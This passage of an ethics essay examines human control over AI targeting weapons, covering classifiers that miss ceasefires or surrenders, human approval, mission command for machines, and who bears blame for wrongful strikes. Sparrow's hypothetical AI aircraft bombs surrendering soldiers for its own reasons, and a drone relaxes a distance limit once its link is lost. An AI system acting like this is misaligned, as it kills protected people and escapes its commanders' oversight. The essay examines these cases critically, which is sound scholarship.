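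But a situation can change in ways that images don't show. Suppose the truck beside the barn is a launcher exactly like those in the training images, but friendly troops captured it an hour ago. Or suppose a ceasefire began at noon. In either case, the classifier still gives the truck a score of 0.97, and the test for unusual images finds nothing. An operator no cleverer than the software could prevent the strike if she heard the news by radio. She wouldn't have to approve each strike, because headquarters could instead recall every drone in the valley, if the drones can still receive the order.

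A surrender is harder to handle from a distance. The law of war forbids attacking people who have surrendered. Designers can foresee surrenders and could train a classifier to spare anyone with raised hands, but people also surrender in other ways. The launcher's crew might wave a shirt from the cab window, or leave the doors open and walk away across the field, and a satellite could easily miss either. An enemy who learned the rule could also put mannequins with raised arms beside every launcher. Soldiers face false surrenders too, but they can shout, wait and watch what the person does next.

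The crew may also surrender after the officer has approved the strike. Her approval can't take that into account, but a supervisor with live video and a working link could still call off the strike. In the test near Bakhmut, as Glavcom relays it, nobody had either, so a Russian soldier who dropped his rifle and raised his hands might still have been attacked.

Proportionality raises a different problem, because the military advantage of a strike may depend on something far from the target. Suppose a convoy of 300 soldiers has to pass within range of the launcher on Monday. By Tuesday the convoy has gone through and the launcher threatens almost nobody, so destroying it brings less military advantage, even though the truck, the barn and the family in the farmhouse are the same on both days.

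Under the threshold rule that allowed for the farmhouse, p > (F + C) / (F + M), the probability required for a strike can change from one day to the next. Suppose the harm of a mistaken strike (F) is 8 and the harm to the farmhouse (C) is 2. On Monday the harm of leaving the launcher alone (M) is 12, so the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5, and an army that follows the rule strikes a truck that has a 0.97 chance of being a launcher. On Tuesday M has fallen to 2, so the threshold is 10/10, or 1, and no probability short of certainty is high enough. Lawyers don't apply proportionality as a formula, but they would also have to consider that leaving the launcher alone had become less harmful.

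No trainer can know what M will be on a given day two years later. A commander planning that day's operations can, and could enter it each morning. But the entry would be outdated if the convoy turned back later in the day. It also wouldn't reflect how one strike changes the value of the next. If a drone has just blocked the only road to the launchers' firing positions, destroying another launcher may gain little, but a second drone that has lost its link can't receive an updated M.

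So particular facts matter in ways that training can't settle, but not all of them require someone to approve each strike. The snow requires a rule, the ceasefire a recall order, the convoy planning by a commander, and the surrender somebody watching.

### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) uses an experience of his own to argue that armies should keep a human in lethal decisions. In August 2009, he was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

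The story itself is better evidence for Santoro's view. Ramos was a trained platoon leader on the spot, judging a particular case with his full attention, and he was wrong because all his sources agreed. A machine with the same inputs would probably have fired too, perhaps with more confidence. Ramos lacked a source that would have contradicted the others, such as the exact positions of his own men. Santoro's doubt about operators who know no more than the system also applies to Ramos, who had no such system.

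Ramos partly agrees. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software would be a decision-support system with a human in the loop, and his experience gives some reason to want one. But it is weak evidence about whether a person decides better or worse than a machine, because one shooting that went wrong can't show how often his judgment had prevented others.

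Ramos's case for human judgment rests on his wider argument about ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos says that soldiers infer which from context while a computer only compares patterns. He may be right, but whether software understands the scene is a separate question from how often it gets the answer wrong. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misread, so he seems to concede that the argument from knowledge is stronger in some places than in others.

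### Whether anyone has weighed this death

The moral argument depends on the premise that somebody has to weigh the reasons for each killing, so better sensors would not answer it. Writers have defended this premise in several ways. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, quote Peter Asaro's view that human judgment is part of what makes a system of justice, and that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." Others say that a machine violates the dignity of the people it kills because it can't recognise their humanity and treats them as objects. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that even if a robot always made the same decisions as a good person, it could not make them for the right reasons, so its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect.

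Asaro's view fits courts better than battlefields. A judge has to consider what the particular defendant did, but the law of war lets a soldier kill an enemy soldier without a hearing, simply because he is an enemy soldier, even if he has not yet done anything. If killing in war required anything like a trial, nearly all of it would be wrong, whether or not machines were involved.

Artillery is an even harder case for the premise. A crew fires at map coordinates because an observer has reported an infantry company in a wood. Nobody in the battery knows exactly who is there, let alone weighs each life. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, gives another example in his interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot launches a missile at what she believes is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance,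 switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises it after launch, and the radar might be on top of a school. Militaries have used such weapons since the 1980s.

The premise is too strong as it stands, unless nearly all artillery fire is murder. It still holds in a weaker form, which requires somebody to weigh the reasons for this attack on the people likely to be there. The observer and the battery commander can do that without knowing anyone's name, because they know which wood is the target, what the company there seems about to do, and whether there is a village behind it. According to an opinion piece on algorithmic targeting in Responsible Statecraft, the law similarly assumes that attackers can state the facts that made the target seem legitimate.

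The people who train a classifier fail even this weaker test, because they don't know that the attack will take place. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators of the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had selected "a target category, not a victim". That description doesn't quite fit them, because they had apparently sent the drone against the tanks at a petrol station, and so were more like an artillery crew than like trainers. It fits the Bakhmut test better, if that happened as the drones' maker says.

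Armies have always killed people as members of a type, as a defender of autonomous weapons might point out, but an old practice can still go too far. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there are limits to how far people should systematise violence, and notes that systematic killing was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. The comparison seems overdone for a missile that attacks radars, but it is more worrying for a program that rates almost everyone in a territory and lists tens of thousands of them as targets.

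Another objection is that an approving officer may not weigh the decision either. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on Ukraine, warns that when there are more targets than anyone could review, a human can be in the loop in name only. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, add that incentives and political resistance to accountability undermine oversight that looks adequate on paper.

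Suppose a committee training a targeting system spends 200 hours deciding how bad it is to kill a farmer by mistake. An officer then approves 1,000 strikes at four seconds each, which takes her 67 minutes. The committee thought much harder than she did about killing farmers in general, but it never considered the particular farmer a strike might kill, and in four seconds she probably didn't either. If somebody has to weigh the reasons for each attack, neither the committee's work nor her approvals meet that requirement. This example doesn't refute the requirement, but it makes the argument's conclusion less useful to an army. Replacing her with better training of the system would lose almost nothing that the moral argument values, while giving her ten minutes per strike and a second source of evidence might gain a good deal.

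### When approval costs lives

The most serious objection is that saving civilians may matter more than who makes which judgement. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that requiring approval before each attack could deprive armies of a tool for reducing civilian deaths. Hua is describing future weapons that learn from their surroundings, and accepts that they would be hard to predict and their decisions hard to explain. Hua argues that they could still be lawful if people could reasonably predict that they would comply with the law. Hua would go further and have engineers program them to minimise civilian harm.

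Suppose 1,000 attacks kill 100 civilians when people approve each one and would kill 60 if the machine decided alone. Anyone who treats the premise about weighing reasons as absolute has to accept 40 more deaths, which would be hard to explain to the families. The premise is more believable as a strong reason that saving enough lives could outweigh, and Shany and Shereshevsky accept roughly this about their own argument for human control.

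An army may not have to choose between keeping the approving officer and preventing the 40 deaths, because it could let the software block strikes without letting it start them. If all 40 deaths came from approved strikes that the software would have refused, this arrangement would prevent them all. The two aims conflict only when people would die during the wait for a person's decision, as when missiles are arriving. A system that kills fewer people per attack may also kill more in total. At 60 deaths per 1,000 attacks, an army that used its new speed to attack 2,000 targets would kill 120 people.

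Hua's proposal also depends on feedback that is seldom available in war. One of Hua's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that became far better than people at the board game Go by playing against itself. Every game of Go ends with an undisputed result, but after an air strike the army may never learn whether the man it killed was a militant. A weapon can't learn to minimise deaths without an accurate count of them.

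Marta Bo (2025) objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapons as if armies had to choose the more accurate of the two. The strike on the school in Minab supports her objection. Staff were reportedly relying on software to flag old data, and comparing the average analyst with the average algorithm would not have revealed this.

### Sparing a lawful target

Shany and Shereshevsky defend human control while granting, for the sake of argument, that machines might follow the law of war better than soldiers do. They worry that a machine built to comply might attack every target the law allows, although the law never requires this.

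Michael Walzer took an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of an enemy trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because he was a poor shot, as he admitted, and partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, and this was "visibly a fellow-creature". Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, worried that if engineers calibrated weapons to use all the force the law allows, people whom a human might have spared would die.

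Soldiers can be cruel as well as merciful. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. He adds that anyone who counts the mercy of soldiers must also count the civilians they deliberately kill. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by basing their argument on choice instead of compassion. They say that as long as a person decides, the outcome stays open and the man on the trench can hope to live. They regard this openness as part of the human dignity of both the soldier who aims and the one who runs.

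It isn't clear that choice can support this argument without compassion. Suppose soldiers spare one lawful target in a hundred out of pity, and a programmer makes a weapon spare one in a hundred at random. The weapon spares just as many people, and everyone in its path has some hope of being spared. Most readers of Orwell would probably still think something was missing, because nobody recognised the man with the trousers as a person like himself. But that recognition is a form of compassion, so Heller's reply applies to it too. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon which imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they add that its restraint would itself follow a script.

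Some restraint can be decided in advance. A commander can forbid attacks on retreating soldiers or limit the number of attacks in a day, and a machine may obey more reliably than angry troops would. Engineers and commanders choose whether a weapon uses all the force the law allows, which answers part of Heyns's worry, but nobody can take pity in advance on a particular man because of his trousers.

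If the decision to kill a man is made in advance, an officer can spare him later only if she sees him. Shany and Shereshevsky count both approval and supervision as meaningful control, and they see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and software that supports a human decision. That difference is small when the officer sees only a yellow box and a score, because nothing prompts her to use her power to spare the man.

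### Command in place of control

Many critics of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", the contested standard that people must have enough information, time and power over an attack for it to count as theirs. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this standard with one under which commanders direct machines as they direct subordinates. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them so that people can control them, and they point out that continuous control depends on radio links an enemy can disrupt.

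Many Western armies already follow a philosophy called mission command. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the limits, and her subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth describes a version of mission command in which the subordinate may be a machine.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rescue. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences keep the helicopters away, so the commander entrusts him to a robotic ground vehicle. It offers three routes, and she picks the one with partial cover. She tells it to put concealment ahead of speed and to notify her, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent. Its message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway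 through and approves it.

In a rescue, this seems sensible, because stopping might have killed the patient. Suppose an armed drone had the same latitude. Its commander has forbidden it to strike within 100 metres of a house, the launcher is parked 93 metres from the farmhouse, and the link is down. If the drone relaxed the limit by 7 percent to serve the commander's purpose, it would be doing roughly what the vehicle did, but going ahead might kill a family, while stopping would only mean missing the launcher. A weapon's limits should apply more strictly when it loses its link, because a commander's later approval can't reverse a death.

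The comparison with a subordinate is also incomplete by Hepworth's own account. In their table of mission command principles, "mutual trust" does not apply to machines. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative apply only in some contexts, while competence and risk acceptance apply fully. They say a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust her in return.

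One-way trust matters most for the things a commander doesn't say. If she orders a lieutenant to destroy the launchers in the valley, she doesn't need to add "unless the crew surrenders" or "unless children are sheltering underneath". She relies on his training and decency. A machine has only the exceptions that somebody built into it or that it learned from data. Hepworth and colleagues hope to shape its choices with constraints and preferences like those that guide the commander. But somebody still has to think of the exceptions beforehand, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the woman in labour.

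Good behaviour can also mislead people about what a machine has learned. Hepworth's team imagines a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily take this for affection, when an oddity in the vehicle's training makes it favour a familiar beacon. Similarly, a commander might trust a drone's judgement because it had held fire near houses twenty times, when it had only learned to hold fire near red roofs.

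Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, compared instructions for autonomous systems to advance care directives, in which patients say how they want to be treated if they can no longer speak. The comparison is helpful, partly because of two differences. A patient makes decisions about her own life, while the people an autonomous weapon attacks haven't consented to its instructions. A doctor also still has to judge whether the patient's situation is the one she had in mind, and there may be nobody to make that judgment before a weapon attacks.

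Army air defence units use a more modest kind of delegation. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) explains that they operate under one of three statuses. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only against targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" against anything not positively identified as friendly. The column argues that the commander makes the controlling judgment when setting the status, not at each shot. It argues that autonomous attacks on warships in the Taiwan Strait should be allowed during a war, but that a person should have to authorise each engagement in a city such as Tehran.

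Varying the rule with the place is sensible, and it fits Ramos's distinction between a city street and the open ocean. But a human gunner under "weapons free" still looks at a particular aircraft and may decide not to fire, while a machine has only the status and its classifier to go by. The column also assumes little civilian traffic in the strait, which is normally a busy shipping route, so somebody would have to check that on the day.

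### How long an advance decision lasts

The comparison with a subordinate applies to what the commander states, but not to what she leaves to his judgment. People can still make some decisions in advance. How bad it is to kill a farmer by mistake doesn't change from day to day, so a committee can settle it before deployment, and probably should. The value of destroying a particular launcher does change, so the commander has to judge it when she plans the operation. If the target is known and the attack will be over in two minutes, her planning may also satisfy the moral requirement that someone weigh the reasons for the attack.

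In a longer attack, someone has to be able to reconsider the decision. A supervisor can recall the drones when a ceasefire begins or stop one when a crew waves a shirt in surrender, but only if her link works and she has time to understand what she sees. The moral argument gives an army more reason to require approval when the attack is likely to kill people and the system has found a target its commander didn't know about. The approving officer then has to weigh the reasons herself, which takes more than four seconds.

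Missile defence needs less human judgement at the moment of firing. An incoming missile has nobody aboard and can't surrender, so good design and a commander's decision to switch the system on may be enough when nothing else is in the sky.

A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process and not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. That approach would suit the two-minute attack. For a drone that searches for targets among farmhouses for six hours, the commander would also have to keep a working link to it and have someone monitor it, or send it out for a much shorter time.

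## Who is responsible for a wrongful strike

A drone may kill a farmer even if its commander keeps a working link to it and puts someone on watch. On the usual view, a person is responsible for a harm if she helped to cause it, knew of the risk or was at fault for not knowing, and had a real chance to act otherwise. With AI targeting, one person may meet the first condition while others meet the second and third.

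### One strike and five people

In a hypothetical case, a classifier that detects missile launchers gives a covered truck beside a barn a score of 0.84. The truck is carrying irrigation pipe. A missile hits the truck and kills a farmer and his two sons.

Five people contributed to the strike. A year before it, a labeller marked photographs of covered trucks as launchers, because her instructions said to and offered no "unclear" option. An engineer set the threshold at 0.8. Her tests had shown that the software often mistook pipe for rocket tubes, and she reported this on page 40 of the manual, assuming that the army would deal with it. The officer who fielded the software sent it to a farming valley without reading that far. The approver had 20 seconds to decide, based on a yellow box and the score. The supervisor watched through the missile's camera and could have steered the missile away,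 but she saw only a tarpaulin until two seconds before impact.

The labeller barely meets even the first condition. If she had labelled one photograph differently, the truck's score might have been 0.8399, and the family would still be dead. Together, the labellers made a large difference, but they were following a rule, so more of the blame belongs to whoever wrote it.

The engineer's contribution is much clearer, because a threshold of 0.9 would have saved the family. She knew about the pipe, and if she was free to choose the threshold, she bears some responsibility, though she did disclose the problem. On these facts, the fielding officer deserves the most blame. He didn't know about the pipe, but he should have, and he could have kept the system away from farms or required a drone to check every covered truck.

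The approver certainly helped to cause the deaths, since no strike happens without approval from the person in the loop. But nothing on her screen suggested that the truck was carrying pipe, and she had no time to send a drone. She would be much more blameworthy if she could have set the truck aside for a second look and didn't bother. The supervisor contributed only by failing to act. That can be enough for blame when someone has the duty and the power to act, but the supervisor had very little power to act in two seconds.

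Small differences in the facts would change who is to blame. If the officer had read page 40 and asked for a fix, and a general had overruled him, the general would bear most of the blame. If nobody could reasonably have found the weakness, the deaths would be an accident of the kind that happens in every war. A responsibility gap is more troubling than an accident because the harm is wrongful, but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it.

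### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that autonomous weapons would produce such gaps routinely. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom to try instead. His argument has five steps:

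1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can, at least typically, answer justly for the deaths it causes.
2. Unless the programmers were negligent, they can't justly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sent it can't either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. So it is wrong for an army to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them.

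The programmers are not to blame, for two reasons. If they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after growing up and leaving home.

The third step is harder to defend, because armies already hold commanders responsible for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that armies could treat autonomous weapons the same way if "autonomous" meant only "unpredictable". But the weapon he imagines chooses its own targets for its own reasons. The commander's orders influence its choice but don't determine it, so the army would be punishing her for a decision she didn't control.

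Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be held responsible, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer and no existing weapon can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the way that matters would be a moral person. The army would then have to mourn the machine's destruction as it mourns a soldier's death, and would no longer have its reason for building robots.

He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't control them but are too young to bear responsibility.

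The argument doesn't cover the launcher classifier, which has no reasons of its own. Sparrow says that existing weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. He also thought that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, until combat became too fast for people. But he noticed that a version of the problem arises even with approval. If a fighter pilot relies on an AI to tell her which aircraft are hostile, and the AI is wrong, it is doubtful whether she is responsible for the result. The approver in the valley is in the same position. For the systems armies use today, then, the problem arises because people depend on information they can't check, whether or not machines ever have wills of their own.

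### The people behind the machine

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard replies that Sparrow's weapon is incoherent because it makes genuine decisions yet isn't responsible for them. He argues that a machine is responsible for its decisions if it really makes them, and that otherwise they belong to the people who designed, built and sent it. He concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us" in his summary for the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

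Child soldiers are an awkward case for Robillard, because a ten-year-old with a rifle seems to make decisions without being fully responsible for them. They are also awkward for Sparrow, because when a child soldier kills a villager, most people blame the adult who gave him the rifle rather than conclude that nobody is to blame. Sparrow could answer that the adult is guilty of using a child, but not of this killing, which the adult didn't control.

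The dispute depends on how much control a commander must have to be responsible for a wrongful strike. Some philosophers think it is enough that the outcome depends on her order. Someone who starts a device that kills one of two strangers at random has killed a person, even though he didn't choose which one. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon among farmhouses can be responsible for a farmer's death without having chosen him as the target.

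This is a good reply when the harm was likely. If the weapon kills wrongly once in 10,000 missions despite every precaution, her order still made the death possible, but she took the sort of risk people take when they drive to work. She may owe the family an explanation and compensation without deserving punishment. Miller similarly argues that the unpredictability of weapons that learn by themselves needn't rule them out under some restricted conditions. A commander who imposed such conditions would have a much better defence than one who did not.

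Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. A victim's family would then know who was responsible, and a general whose career depended on the classifier would probably make sure that somebody read its documentation.

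Accepting blame, though, is different from deserving it. If a woman volunteers to serve a thief's sentence, the court hasn't punished the thief. A general who agreed in advance to take the blame could owe the family an explanation and her resignation, but whether prison would be just depends on what she knew and could have changed.

### The moral crumple zone

Even when someone early in the chain deserves the blame, the public may blame someone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest operator took the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses it for a person who absorbs blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

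One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error. Operators had made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying the reactor with water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the tank reading they relied on instead was false. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

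In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off because Uber's system was in control. Yet within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. The driver was in effect on the loop, since her job was to watch and take over in an emergency.

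Elish objects that people treat the operator's mistake as the whole explanation and pay little attention to designers, managers and regulators. She doesn't claim that these operators did nothing wrong. The safety driver, for example, was apparently looking down.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators weren't blamed. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had given no dose. The technicians' only sign of the overdoses was that patients complained of pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after accidents that attract publicity before anyone has investigated them. Her article concerns public blame, mostly in the United States, and does not address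 legal liability.

When a rule requires a person to approve every strike, that person is an obvious candidate for responsibility. The rule ensures that she helps cause each strike, which is the first condition of responsibility, but it does not ensure that she knows the risk or has a real chance to refuse. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) calls the result "accountability by default" and proposes three tests of whether an approver really decides. First, she must be able to explain why the system recommended the target and know what it tends to get wrong. Second, she must have time for a legal assessment. Third, she must be free to reject even a recommendation with a very high score. The approver in the valley fails at least the first two. If the army punished only her, the threshold and the 20-second limit would remain, and her replacement would probably approve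 a strike on the next truckload of pipe.

An operator who approves a strike in a hurry can still be guilty. B., the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, also said he knew that the most common mistake happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to someone else. If that is accurate, he approved strikes while aware of a serious risk. How much blame he deserves then depends largely on whether he could have slowed down. The superiors who allowed such brief reviews would also be responsible.

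### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the conditions under which people remain responsible for what a machine does. It starts from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who say that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger, and still stay indoors. He isn't fully responsible, because his decision-making doesn't respond enough to reasons. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and applies the same two conditions to it.

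Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and the facts that matter to those reasons. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. If the commander wants to destroy launchers and spare farmers, the system should mark the truck if it carries rockets but not if it carries pipe.

A system can have a good record and still fail this test. In one example, a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A classifier that identifies launchers by their tarpaulins makes the same mistake, even in a week when most of the covered trucks happen to be launchers.

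Their second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame her for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car when it hits someone but is responsible because he earlier chose to drink, knowing he would drive.

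Tracing blame back to earlier choices can also make an approver responsible for accepting her post. Van den Hoven argues that before take-off a pilot should check, or have others check, whether the cockpit's automatic systems will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he skips the check and the system then locks him out, he may be to blame. If he reasonably relied on the engineers, the blame passes to them. An approver who never asks what she will be able to see in the 20 seconds she has to decide is like the pilot who skips the check, unless her orders gave her no choice.

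The same person must have both kinds of understanding. In the valley, the engineer understood the software but assumed that the army would answer for its use, while the officer accepted that he would answer for it but overestimated the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this combination as a responsibility gap. Whether the case fits their definition, though, depends largely on why the officer was mistaken. If he simply didn't read the manual, there is no gap, because he was in a position to understand the software, but there may be one if the army had never trained him to understand page 40.

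The tracing condition does not require this person to be present at the attack, so a designer can satisfy it as well as an operator can. This is the best philosophical support for judgment before deployment, because it explains how someone could have control over a strike she will never see.

The support is limited because the system must also satisfy tracking. Even if a designer understands her classifier perfectly and accepts full responsibility for it, it will still mark a launcher that her own side captured an hour ago. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018 that a robot starting attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They also doubted that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough, since a general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place and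 whether an enemy could tamper with it.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give designers a necessary role, but a smaller one than the operator's. They require sound design, testing and training, as well as operators who make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. On their account, even excellent design can't make up for an approver who knows nothing about the truck.

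Tracing requires at least one person to have all the necessary understanding, and fifty people with a fiftieth each would not meet the requirement. In this respect, it concentrates responsibility rather than spreading it thinly over everyone who worked on a system. People also do not have to divide responsibility into shares, just as two men who push a boulder onto a house are each responsible for all the deaths inside.

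The greater danger is that armies could satisfy the tracing condition only on paper. One chief engineer who understands the classifier and accepts the blame would meet the condition for every strike by every unit that uses it. After 10,000 strikes in countries she has never visited, her acceptance may not mean much to any one victim's family. The condition also doesn't specify how her blame compares with the fielding officer's. An army could reduce both problems by naming a different person to answer for each decision, such as setting the threshold or choosing the valley.

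### Mistake, negligence and intent

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Santoro, who wants the decisive judgment to come at the design stage, would judge engineers and procurement officers by a distinction that armies already apply to soldiers. A soldier who bombs a white van full of civilians after honestly misreading the signs faces different consequences from one who acts knowingly or recklessly. In his view, an engineer who followed established protocols in good faith likewise bears a different kind of responsibility from one who cut corners or ignored known failures, as does a procurement officer who evaluated the system rigorously from one who didn't.

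If the engineer in the valley had tested the classifier on farm machinery and found no problem, she would have made an honest mistake. If she had skipped that test to meet a deadline, she would have been negligent. If she had found the problem and hidden it to win a contract, she would have done something much worse, even without wanting any farmer to die.

This seems a fair way to decide who should lose a job, a promotion or a contract. Santoro says the legal frameworks for such distinctions already exist and that armies need only extend them deliberately to the new roles. That may be harder than he suggests, because many engineers are civilians at private companies, and courts-martial generally have no authority over them.

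Criminal responsibility is also hard to establish, because criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise. Its war crime of attacking civilians covers only intentional attacks on them, and nobody in the valley meant to attack a farmer.

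Any general who begins a long bombing campaign can be practically certain that it will kill somebody by mistake, but the law doesn't treat that knowledge as proof that the general attacked civilians on purpose. The same reasoning applies to the engineer, though a prosecutor might reply that she knew some farmers would die. If each strike has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 strikes include no wrong one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, so she could be as certain as the general that somebody would be killed by mistake.

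Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, is a much better fit for the engineer who hid the problem. Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for a war crime, and a prosecutor would have to prove what she knew when she set the threshold, perhaps years before the strike. Ordinary negligence is generally not enough, and most design failures are probably negligent at worst, so Santoro's middle category would matter far more inside an army than in a war crimes court.

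### Commanders and states

Legal scholars have looked for other doctrines that might fill the gap, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* introduces Neha Jain's survey of them. An obvious candidate is command responsibility, under which a superior is criminally liable if she knew or should have known about her subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

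Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that the doctrine of superior responsibility depends on a relationship between people, and that control over a weapon differs from authority over a person. So even if commanders learn to direct drones as they direct lieutenants, a court couldn't convict a commander as the drone's superior.

The commander is still the approver's superior, but command responsibility applies only if the approver committed a crime, and an approver who honestly trusted the yellow box has not committed one. The doctrine therefore fails in the cases where the approver is most like a crumple zone. It would work better against a colonel who ignored reports that his approvers were knowingly authorizing attacks on civilians. A court could also try a commander for her own decision, such as releasing a weapon that she knew couldn't tell farmers from soldiers.

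A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, because international law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as acts of the state. If the strike in the valley broke the law of war, the state owes reparation, whichever of the five people was most at fault. This rule suits errors with many small causes, because the family doesn't have to prove what any one person knew.

Not every mistaken strike is unlawful, and a victim's family can rarely sue a foreign government. Compensation also doesn't establish who should have caught the mistake. The parties to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, their agreement goes no further.

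### What an inquiry would need

Any legal route requires investigators to find out who knew what. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) observes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and argues that AI systems can make responsibility easier to trace by keeping detailed records of the information considered and the options rejected. In Filler's view, these records supply the evidence for holding a commander to account and don't excuse her.

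For the strike in the valley, the useful records would differ from person to person.

| Person | Records | What they would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | The photographs, each annotator's vote, the labelling rule and its author | Whether the instructions caused the confusion |
| Engineer | Test results for each kind of vehicle, and every change of threshold with a name, date and reason | What she knew, and whether the choice was hers |
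| Fielding officer | His signature on a list of known weaknesses, and the area he approved | Whether he knew about the pipe |
| Approver | Her screen as it looked at the time, the files she opened, the deadline, and what happened after earlier refusals | Whether she had a real chance to refuse |
| Supervisor | The video that reached her, with its delay and any breaks in the link | Whether she could have stopped the missile |

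The army should also keep the exact version of the software. Investigators could then run the satellite image through it again, alongside pictures of similar trucks with and without rockets, to find out whether the classifier was responding to tubes or only to tarpaulins. They couldn't learn this from a log that contains only the score of 0.84.

Incomplete records can also leave an officer with blame that belongs partly to others. If the system logs each approval under the officer's name but logs changes to the threshold under a shared login, investigators will find the officer first and may never find the engineer who changed the threshold.

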